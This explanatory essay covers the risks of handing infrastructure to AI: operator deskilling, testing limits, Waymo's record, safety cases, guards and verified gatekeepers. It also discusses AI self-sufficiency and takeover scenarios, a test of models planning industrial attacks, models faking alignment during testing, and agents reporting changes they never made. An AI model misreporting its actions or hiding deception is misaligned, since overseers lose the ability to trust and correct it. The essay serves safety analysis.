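Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. This could happen without anyone deciding to hand over the infrastructure. A company needs fewer trainees when an AI system does the routine work. If it stops hiring and careers last 30 years, about a third of its operators will have left after ten years, starting with the most experienced. If the system then fails for more than a few hours, the company may have nobody who can run the plant without it. It also can't borrow operators from other companies if many of them have stopped hiring too.

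Companies could run short of skilled workers even if AI never fully replaces them. Price (2026) warns in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended that hospitals stop training radiologists. Ten years later, that advice looks premature. A country that followed similar advice about grid operators could lose them before it had an AI system that could do their jobs.

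Price's historical example is COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few students learn. When unemployment claims soared at the start of the pandemic in 2020, American states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their benefits systems running. This worked because those programmers were still alive and remembered the language. Bringing back retired nuclear plant operators would be harder, because they would first have to learn about every modification made since they left.

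AI and infrastructure also depend on each other. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI needs data centres, electricity and water to run them, and telecommunications to carry the data. After a national blackout, a grid operator that relied on a remote AI system might need it to restore power, while the system itself needed power from the grid to run. Backup generators at the data centre would help until their fuel ran out, as long as the communication lines still worked. Keeping a smaller model on the operator's own protected power supply would help more, and so would keeping people who can restart a grid from printed procedures.

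Price proposes a reserve of critical workers, with programmes to train people, preserve knowledge and keep skills in use. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place now, before adding them becomes difficult and expensive. Their account of displacement is a forecast, and some utilities may keep enough staff without being told to. But a reserve costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and the response to the 2011 recommendations in Texas showed how readily owners postpone such spending when it is voluntary.

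### An AI that no longer needs human operators

Dependence on people also limits AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone that would remove this limit: a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. These systems would have to run power stations, repair machines, mine raw materials, and make chips and robots.

1. AI systems today depend on people, who run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips.
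2. A system that planned ahead would therefore have reason to avoid a disaster that stopped those people from working.
3. People could also shut the system down by refusing to do that work.
4. A self-sufficient AI would not depend on people, so neither of these checks would apply to it.

Sceptics mostly doubt that AI will get that far. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in 2025 that physical limits are an obstacle, because an AI that tried to take over would need robots, a source of power and the infrastructure to maintain itself. A blog post from the research group AI Impacts concludes that an AI that relied on a human-run electricity grid would destroy itself by killing everyone. Without people, the grid would probably collapse within days, and a data centre with solar panels would still need replacement parts.

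Others think a much smaller start would be enough. In one thought experiment, a single capable AI runs on a chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. It collects chips and panels from abandoned buildings and makes copies of itself. It doesn't need the grid, so a grid collapse wouldn't stop it. But the old chips would eventually run out or wear out, and the AI would then need one of the most complicated supply chains in the world to make new ones. The thought experiment also assumes that the robots can repair themselves with whatever they find, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

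In January 2026, Cotra considered AI self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this timing with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argues that it may never happen. They discuss tacit knowledge, the profit motive and the shortcomings of humanoid robots. Competition could speed up progress, since a chip company would save money if its factories could run without staff. A useful early sign would be one essential sector that could keep producing something, however inefficiently, if everybody stayed at home. Modern farms would produce almost nothing in those conditions, despite their powerful machines.

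An AI system that could run all the infrastructure would still be far from self-sufficient, because operating a power station is much easier than manufacturing a new one. But it would remove one of the main obstacles to self-sufficiency. The optimists' hope that one system could do all the operators' work is therefore also a reason for concern, because the more of that work the system could do, the less it would depend on human operators.

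The check was never very strong, though. It gives a system no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves enough people alive and working to maintain it. It also doesn't restrain a system that doesn't plan for its own survival, or one that is wrong about what it depends on. A model that is wrong about how pumps work would cause the same damage whether or not it needed people. Mueller's objection is strong against the scenario in which an AI replaces humanity, but it has little bearing on shared errors or lost skills.

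### Disrupting infrastructure and running it

An AI system that can't run infrastructure reliably might still be able to disrupt it. Suppose a day's work in a control room requires 100 correct decisions, and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, independently. It will get through a day without an error only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). That is a poor record for an operator, but someone who wanted to cause trouble might need only one of the 100 decisions to go wrong.

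Luuk similarly argues that an agent with enough control can have large effects with little intelligence or understanding. An AI system that isn't good enough to run a grid is therefore still dangerous if somebody puts it in charge of one.

AI is already fairly good at planning deliberate disruption. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent, so being an advanced model doesn't guarantee this ability. The best models in *EngiWorld* almost never completed ordinary engineering work that involved several programs. The two tests are too different to compare their scores directly, but they give no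 reason to think a model must master the engineering before it can threaten the equipment.

A plan that succeeds in a test is still far from causing a national catastrophe. Real plants have protective relays, manual controls and people who notice when something is wrong, and site-specific knowledge is as hard for an attacker to get as for an AI operator. Lasting disruption is much harder to cause than brief disruption because operators begin restoring service at once. The harm depends heavily on whether those operators are still there and still know how to restore it.

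## How much evidence would show that such a system is safe enough

Before an AI system takes charge of a gas network or a power grid, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers in other industries do this by setting a maximum failure rate. They then look for assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably.

### Target failure rates in three industries

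Civil aviation has one of the strictest safety targets. Regulators require that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not be expected even once in the working lives of all aircraft of one type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that such a failure may therefore happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, since a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

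A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when the temperature or pressure leaves its safe range, and then it must shut the reactor down. Engineers therefore count its failures per demand (each time it is needed) rather than per hour. For the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B in England, they originally aimed for no more than one failure in 10,000 demands.

Oil, gas and chemical companies use the standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, which define four levels of reliability for safeguards. For safeguards that rarely have to act, the lowest level permits up to one failure in 10 demands, and the highest permits up to one in 10,000. Companies choose a level by working backwards from the harm they can tolerate. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates very roughly that the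 highest risk American oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. (MIRI is a research institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.) Suppose a vessel reaches a dangerous pressure once in ten years, and one person would die each time without a safeguard. To stay within that limit, the safeguard may fail at most once in 1,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001).

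### Why testing alone is not enough

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour, its chance of getting through n hours without failing is e^(−rn). Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they can't rule out is

r = 3 / n

To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours on average, testers would need to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

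| Target | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 demands (the pressure safeguard) | 3,000 demands |
| Once in 10,000 demands (Sizewell B's original target) | 30,000 demands |
| Once in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |
| Once in a billion hours (civil aviation) | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument about software in 1993 in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, as did Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Butler and Finelli also concluded that running several different versions of a program side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would first have to show that the versions fail independently, which would take just as much testing.

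### How understanding a design reduces the burden

Regulators certify aircraft without 340,000 years of testing. Engineers get most of their confidence by examining how the aircraft's systems work and looking for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without such knowledge, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another n without one. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that the system has no dangerous fault, then after the same n hours it will probably run for another 10n without a failure.

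The effect of this prior confidence is easy to calculate. Let c be the engineers' confidence before testing that there is no fault, and x the chance that a faulty system would get through the n hours of testing anyway. Once the system has passed, its chance of surviving another 10n hours is

(c + (1 − c) × x¹¹) / (c + (1 − c) × x)

Nobody knows x, so a cautious engineer uses whatever value gives the worst answer.

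| Confidence before testing | Chance of another 10n hours without failure, at worst |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |

Testing adds little here, and nearly all the reassurance comes from the confidence engineers had before testing. That confidence is a judgement, but aviation's record supports it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from failing to check that the software met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor.

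Engineers can also gather the evidence in stages. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, and about 10,000 hours of testing would support that if engineers were already highly confident in the aircraft. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are flying. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider it acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start.

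### What Waymo's mileage shows

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of AI in charge of dangerous equipment. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In an analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo estimates that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

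These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,026 for human drivers. Because the counts are large, chance variation in Waymo's crashes could shift the 82 percent reduction by only about three points either way. Waymo did the analysis itself, but an independent study of about 50 million miles also found that its cars crashed less often. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause or suffer fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where the cars normally drive.

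The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so average drivers would have had about three over the 271.3 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 divided by 271.3 million, or 11 per billion miles, which is about the human average. One fatal crash would raise the bound to about 17 per billion.

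To show a death rate of one per billion miles, the cars would need to drive three billion miles without a death. They drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so starting from zero this would take up to 14 years. The large fall in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, because serious and fatal crashes share many causes. But this inference could be wrong if the deaths come from unusual situations.

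Results for a single city can be even weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. An average driver would have had a 30 percent chance (e^(−1.2)) of also having none.

A good average can also hide a weakness in one situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that the problem persisted despite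 an earlier restriction and corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere.

Waymo's mileage did little to predict this. The company's comparison with human drivers, covering data to December 2025, used crash rates for surface streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Construction closures are not rare. Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake until someone corrects it, as can copies of one AI model.

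### Many rare faults

Correcting faults as they appear works well if there are only a few of them. Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Koopman to explain why this approach may work badly for AI. In the example, two systems fail equally often but have very different collections of faults.

| | A few less rare faults | Many very rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious faults | 100 | 100,000 |
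| How often each one causes a failure | Once in 100 million demands | Once in 100 billion demands |
| How often the system fails | Once in a million demands | Once in a million demands |
| Faults found after a billion demands | All 100 | About 1,000 |
| Failure rate once engineers have fixed those faults | Close to zero | About 1 percent lower than before |

Both systems will have failed about 1,000 times in those billion demands. The engineers' repairs make the system with 100 faults almost perfect, but the system with 100,000 faults keeps failing in new ways, nearly as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that general AI models resemble the second system. They expect minor failures to become less frequent as models improve, but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones.

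The example assumes that each repair removes one fault, but retraining a model might remove thousands of related faults at once, or introduce new ones. Waymo's record is also mildly encouraging, because its advantage over human drivers is greater for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general. However, that comparison doesn't show how fast the remaining faults are disappearing. Nobody can tell from a failure rate alone which collection of faults a system has.

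### What changes with several sectors

A driverless car has one job, and a fleet repeats it millions of times a week. A system that runs several sectors faces many more combinations of conditions. Suppose engineers distinguish ten conditions in each of five sectors, such as frozen gas wells or low reservoirs. Testing the sectors separately would cover 50 conditions, but there are 100,000 ways to combine one from each sector.

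Most of these combinations may be harmless, since many parts of infrastructure affect one another only weakly. Testing every combination of two sectors' conditions would take 1,000 scenarios, and testing every combination of three would take 10,000. Tests of two would cover the loop between gas and electricity in Texas, but they could miss a situation like Denton's, where a loss of gas led the city to cut power to its water pumps. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 in each of the 10,000 scenarios, testers would need 3,000 successful runs per scenario, or 30 million simulated emergencies. Fast computers might be able to run that many, so the number of combinations isn't a decisive objection by itself.

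It is harder to know whether the simulations are right, because real compound emergencies are too rare to test them much. Texas had severe freezes in February 2011 and February 2021. An AI system that had run the state's grid perfectly between them would have had a clean record of about ten years, or 88,000 hours, that included no freeze of that severity. The formula 3/n holds only if future hours are like past ones, and the hours that matter most in infrastructure, such as those during a severe freeze, are different from normal operation.

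Bloomfield and Rushby say that for a statistical test to be valid, testers must choose cases at random from the situations the system will meet, in the right proportions. They must also reproduce the real environment and judge every answer correctly. The usual benchmarks for AI don't meet these conditions. A simulator of the Texas grid wouldn't meet them either if it relied on the power stations' unreliable stated minimum temperatures. Marking can also go wrong, as when the program that marked Trashchenkov's power benchmark rejected three correct answers.

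A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that general models can fake agreement with their developers' aims. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to conceal deception, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Infrastructure operators have good reason to worry about hidden failures, which often come to light only in an emergency.

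Updates reduce the value of existing evidence. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, each version has about 2,190 hours of operation at one site. With no failures, this supports a failure rate of at most one failure in 730 hours, or about one a month. Using the model at 1,000 sites would improve the bound a thousandfold if the sites were independent, but 1,000 copies that all run through the same mild spring are still untested in winter. Engineers can carry over confidence from an old version if they can show what changed. They can often trace a change in conventional software to one part of the program, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways the developers did not intend.

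### Whether anyone can understand an AI system well enough

Strong prior confidence could make up for much of this missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI components can't currently provide it.

1. Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates.
2. Engineers therefore need strong reasons, based on how a system works, to believe that it has few or no dangerous faults.
3. Developers produce an AI model by training it on examples, and nobody understands the result well enough to say what it will do in every relevant situation.
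4. So nobody can have high assurance in the AI component itself, and any high assurance in the whole system must come from somewhere else.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, is one possible answer to the third premise. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 neurons and took in five numbers, while large language models have billions of parameters. Later tools handle bigger networks, but they mostly prove that a small change to an input won't change the output, so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change would pass. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) also points to a lack of formal specifications for large networks. An engineer can specify exactly when a drone should turn,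 but would struggle to specify what it means to run a gas network well.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models produced its answers. When it added two numbers, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, however, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. This is real progress, and it shows why operators shouldn't rely on a model's own explanations. But the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and assurance depends on how a model handles prompts that nobody has tested.

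Jason Gross and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny models that pick the largest number from a list, and a more faithful understanding of how a model worked let them prove higher minimums. The method works in principle, but picking the largest number is much simpler than balancing a power grid.

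So the third premise still looks right for large models, although it describes present methods and could become false. Partial understanding would also be useful. If researchers could raise engineers' confidence from 10 to 50 percent, the chance in the earlier calculation would rise from 16 to 60 percent. That is far short of what aviation needs, but it might be enough for a system with little authority.

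Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they say that language models have no model of the world and so are "completely unpredictable". A completely unpredictable system would be very unlikely to achieve the near-perfect results of the two best agents in Trashchenkov's benchmark. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and Rushby allow that language models may form an implicit picture of the world during training. Their argument about assurance doesn't depend on language models lacking such a picture, since one could represent the grid very accurately without anyone being able to prove it.

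In some jobs, such as proposing new relay settings, nobody needs to understand how the AI reached its answer, because engineers can check the settings with conventional tools before installing them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but warn that the checking tools may be unable to analyse a very original design. Such checking suits planning better than an unfolding emergency, where there may be no reliable simulation of what happens next.

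### An absolute rate or the human record

Human operators could not meet aviation's standard of proof either. Nobody understands a dispatcher's brain well enough to predict every decision, and a 75-question written licensing exam can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion. It can seem unfair to demand stronger evidence for an AI system than for the people it would assist or replace.

The best argument for comparing AI with people is that waiting allows harm that could have been prevented. If Waymo's estimate is right, there would have been 841 more injury crashes in those five areas if regulators had kept its cars off the road until someone proved a very low death rate. An AI system that ran a grid better than people do would likewise prevent harm every year.

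The public may not accept this reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country had about 3,200 traffic deaths a year at the time. They think it's plausible that driverless cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At 30 miles an hour, that means about one fatal accident every 330 million to 3.3 billion hours, which is close to aviation's target. California banned Waymo's cars from freeways despite their good record on city streets.

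The risk of simultaneous failures is a better reason than public reaction to hold a cross-sector AI system to a stricter standard than human operators. Companies that run copies of the same model can all fail at once, even if the average number of failures doesn't rise. An AI system could therefore match the average human failure rate and still make a national disaster much more likely.

The worst failures are also too rare under human operators to allow a direct comparison. If human operators have a failure like Britain's in August 2019 once every ten years, an AI system would need to run for 30 years without one to show that it was no worse. Thirty similar countries could collect that evidence in a single year, but only if their systems failed independently, which they wouldn't if they all used the same model.

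Smaller events provide evidence sooner. A regulator could compare how often the grid's frequency leaves its normal range, or how long customers wait for reconnection, with and without the AI system. The baseline should be operators with the best available tools, including AI advice, because that is the realistic alternative to handing over control. As with Waymo's injuries and deaths, small failures help predict large ones only if they have similar causes. In Spain, the voltage was still within its permitted range shortly before the whole grid collapsed.

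British safety law shows that the two standards can work together. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. Below that ceiling, companies must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". For infrastructure, comparing the system with people makes sense for harms that happen often enough to measure. Disasters that cross sectors need an absolute ceiling, because no record of human performance is long enough to derive one from.

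Suppose a government decided that an AI system may cause a nationwide failure no more than once in 1,000 years. Showing this by testing alone would take 3,000 years. But if a guard like the one at the Korean plant stopped 999 of every 1,000 actions that would cause such a failure, the AI system could attempt one a year and still meet the target. Three years without an attempt would be enough to show that the system stays within that limit, and 3,000 successful tests would be enough to show that the guard is that reliable, provided the system and the guard didn't make the same mistakes.

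## How a safety case for a cross-sector system could be built

A guard that blocks 999 of every 1,000 dangerous actions is useful only if someone has worked out which actions are dangerous. That analysis, the tests of the guard and the reasons for trusting them belong in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and engineers now write them for cars, health care and high-rise buildings too.

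### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the pressure in this pipeline will stay below its limit". The evidence might be test records for a relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. The argument is the reasoning that connects the records to the claim. In this case, the valve opens below the limit and releases gas faster than the compressor can add it. Without the argument, a reader might accept perfect test records for a valve that is too small. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of gap in a published framework for AI, which gave evidence but no argument for a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

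The context is the particular pipeline, compressor, weather and staff. If the company installs a bigger compressor, the valve and its test records stay the same, but the safety argument may fail. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it might hurt frail residents, so its designers have to limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are maintenance staff, who must be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. McDermid and colleagues also found it harder to analyse an electric motor for every vehicle that might use it than for one actual design. A general AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

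A safety case can be detailed and well organised but still wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed its safety case. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the case had already assumed that the aircraft was safe. Engineers call this "paper safety". *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* similarly warns that asking researchers to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. But writing the argument down can also make them consider rare failures that ordinary tests miss.

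One remedy is to have a separate team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. McDermid and colleagues see considerable merit in the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Habli co-wrote both papers. It still seems worth paying someone to look for flaws in the safety argument for a system that nobody fully understands, whether or not the result is called a risk case.

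### A cold spell and its hazards

On 30 January 2019, during extreme cold in Michigan, a fire broke out at a compressor station owned by the gas company Consumers Energy. According to *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), the company realised within a few hours that demand might exceed supply, and it asked its largest customers to use less. It also bought extra gas for delivery that day, but only 61 percent arrived, and the pressure was still falling that evening. Gas takes time to travel, so companies usually prepare for cold weather by storing extra gas in their pipelines at higher pressure.

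Suppose the gas and electricity companies in one region want an AI system, the coordinator, to help them through cold spells. It can do three things:

- raise the pressure in the pipelines before the cold arrives
- shift generation between gas-fired power stations, depending on how much gas can reach each one
- choose which circuits to switch off when the grid operator orders a cut in demand.

The grid operator still decides how large the cut should be.

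The safety case begins with a list of hazards, or situations that could lead to harm. Engineers often compile it using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply a set of guidewords to each function of a system. McDermid and colleagues list the guidewords "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". Bloomfield and Rushby also ask what happens if an output is late, and suggest that AI may need new guidewords such as "is a lie".

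| Guideword | What the coordinator might do | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leave a gas compressor off the list of sites that must keep their power | The compressor stops and gas pressure falls |
| Commission | Switch off circuits when nobody has ordered a cut | Homes lose their heating in dangerous cold |
| Too much | Raise the pipeline pressure too far | The pipe could rupture |
| Late | Start storing gas after the cold has arrived | Power stations run short before the gas reaches them |
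| Other than | Read a "gas day" figure as a calendar-day figure | The grid operator counts on gas that will not be there |
| Is a lie | Report a switching operation that it never carried out | Operators plan around a cut that has not happened |

The last row is a realistic concern, because agents at the Korean air-drying plant reported changes they had not made.

Guidewords work well for finding ways a system might depart from its intended behaviour, but less well for finding hazards that arise when everything works as intended. For example, the coordinator might correctly shift generation to the power stations with the fullest pipeline while the gas company correctly follows its own rule of supplying homes first. The power stations would then run short of gas. Gas and electricity engineers would have to go through the list together to find such conflicts.

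### Dividing the claims

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" from "downstream" safety work on AI. Developers of general models do upstream work, testing what a model can do and how it might cause harm regardless of the setting. Safety engineers do downstream work, analysing one system in one setting. For example, upstream tests might show that a model often confuses units of time, but only downstream analysis can show that this would leave a power station without gas.

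The paper's modular safety case joins the two. One module covers the general model, with evidence such as benchmark tests and attempts by experts to make it misbehave. Another covers a version adapted for a particular purpose, including any documents it searches. A system module covers the equipment, people and safeguards around the model, and an ethics module covers trade-offs, such as whether homes or power stations should get scarce gas. The paper adapts this design from *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, in which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue for assessing the whole system and not only the model.

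Separate modules save work, because the gas company and the electricity company can use the same evidence about the general model. Al-Refai and colleagues want to take this further, with one assurance framework for AI agents in many engineering fields and graded certification levels like those in aviation. But the coordinator's system module has to cover two companies and the connection between them, so it makes sense to split it into three.

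| Part of the case | Example of a claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General model | It reports truthfully what it has done | Partial. Tests cover familiar tasks better than a rare freeze. |
| Gas installation | No command can push the pressure above the limit | Strong, if separate pressure limiters exist and engineers test them. |
| Gas installation | The list of sites that need outside power is complete | Weak until someone inspects the sites. |
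| Electricity installation | No command can switch off a hospital's circuit | Strong, if a separate lock prevents it. |
| Electricity installation | Power stations will run at their stated minimum temperatures | Weak. Most of the freezing failures in Texas happened above those temperatures. |
| Link between the sectors | Switching off the chosen circuits will reduce the gas supply by no more than a stated amount | Very weak. |

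The evidence gets worse towards the bottom of the table. The official inquiry into the Texas blackout could not determine how much gas production the deliberate power cuts had stopped. Engineers also have trouble predicting which power stations will fail. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) finds that research linking weather to power failures has advanced much further for heatwaves and wind than for winter cold. Some earlier simulations of winter storms took their failure rates from a single past event. The paper sets out to develop a better method, but its estimates would still need checking against the next severe freeze.

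The link also makes the two companies' safety arguments circular. The gas company assumes that its compressors will have electricity, and the electricity company assumes that its power stations will have gas. Both arguments could be valid and still not show that either supply will continue, because each relies on the other's conclusion. A reviewer who read only one company's case would not notice this. Backup generators can break the circle. If they can run every compressor for 24 hours, the gas company can show that gas will flow for a day even if the grid fails, and the electricity company can base its own argument on that.

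Claims about the general model are difficult in a different way. McDermid and colleagues summarise four kinds of argument from *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal for applying safety cases to advanced AI. The first is that the model is unable to do serious harm, which is hard to argue for a coordinator that must be able to switch off circuits. The second is that the model reliably behaves as intended, but current evidence can't support this for very low failure rates. The third is that a trusted AI adviser has judged the model safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this highly questionable, because the adviser may share the model's mistakes unless it is a different model with different training data. The remaining argument is that other measures will prevent harm even if the model is wrong. *Safety Cases* rated 16 specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would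 apply to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

### An independent guard

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting as little trust as possible in an AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems, called guards, that engineers can analyse by conventional methods. Their report compares several designs, which differ mainly in where the guard gets its information.

Any system that acts on the world needs a picture of the world's current state, such as which breakers are open, and a model of how the world works, such as how a pump affects pressure. In one design, a guard checks the AI's actions using the same picture as the AI, so it can catch a bad decision but not an error in the picture, such as an outdated breaker reading. A stronger design adds a backup guard that has its own sensors and doesn't use AI. For example, a pressure limiter with its own gauge would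 still work if every figure in the AI's memory were wrong.

Such guards are easier to build for infrastructure than for driverless cars, because a pressure gauge doesn't have to recognise anything, while a car usually needs AI just to recognise a pedestrian. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path.

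Simple guards tend to act late and crudely, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining them in layers, as nuclear plants already do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system acts only if both fail. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns less frequent, while the safety case relies on the shutdown system. The coordinator could have a similar arrangement. One guard would compare each plan with the list of gas sites, and the existing pressure limiters and frequency relays would be the last defence.

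This approach assumes that the guard can measure the danger in time and respond safely. A pressure limiter can do both. A guard against cutting power to gas wells may be able to do neither, because the wells may already have frozen by the time a gauge shows falling pressure, and there may be no safe way to stop. A train can halt and a reactor can shut down, but a grid that is short of power must disconnect someone. In February 2021, when the Texas grid was minutes from a possible collapse, a guard that only blocked a flawed list of circuits to disconnect could have caused the total blackout it was supposed to prevent. The guard would need a substitute it could use at once, such as a list that engineers from both companies had approved in the autumn.

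### A verified gatekeeper

A more ambitious approach is to require a mathematical proof before the AI system may act. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out such a plan for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The safeguard, called a gatekeeper, would work roughly as follows in the cold-spell example.

1. Engineers and AI systems build a mathematical model of the gas and electricity networks, and teams of people audit it.
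2. People write a specification of what counts as safe. For instance, the coordinator may not raise the probability that a town loses its gas by more than one in 10,000, compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the coordinator meets the specification in the model.
4. A small program, which engineers have itself verified, checks the proof. The coordinator may act only if the proof passes.

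The AI system that finds the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong proof would fail the check. The proof is often a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check.

A very simple certificate could be a gas budget. Suppose a pipeline holds 120 units of gas above the minimum it needs. During an eight-hour night, customers and power stations will take out 100 units an hour, and the coordinator has arranged for 90 to flow in. The pipeline loses 10 units an hour, so it will still be 40 units above the minimum in the morning. Anyone can check this sum, even if the coordinator had to search through thousands of combinations of suppliers and power stations to find the plan.

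Now suppose that 40 of the 90 units are same-day purchases and only 61 percent of them arrive, as in Michigan. The inflow is then 74.4 units an hour, the store shrinks by 25.6 units an hour, and the pipeline runs short after less than five hours. The arithmetic in the certificate was correct, but it relied on suppliers delivering what they had sold. A better model would include the chance of poor deliveries, if someone knew it.

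ARIA has since moved away from testing this approach on infrastructure. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. The first-round projects will run to completion. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes, which it is now developing with industrial partners. This work is a useful start, but it is still far from producing a gatekeeper that could run a gas network.

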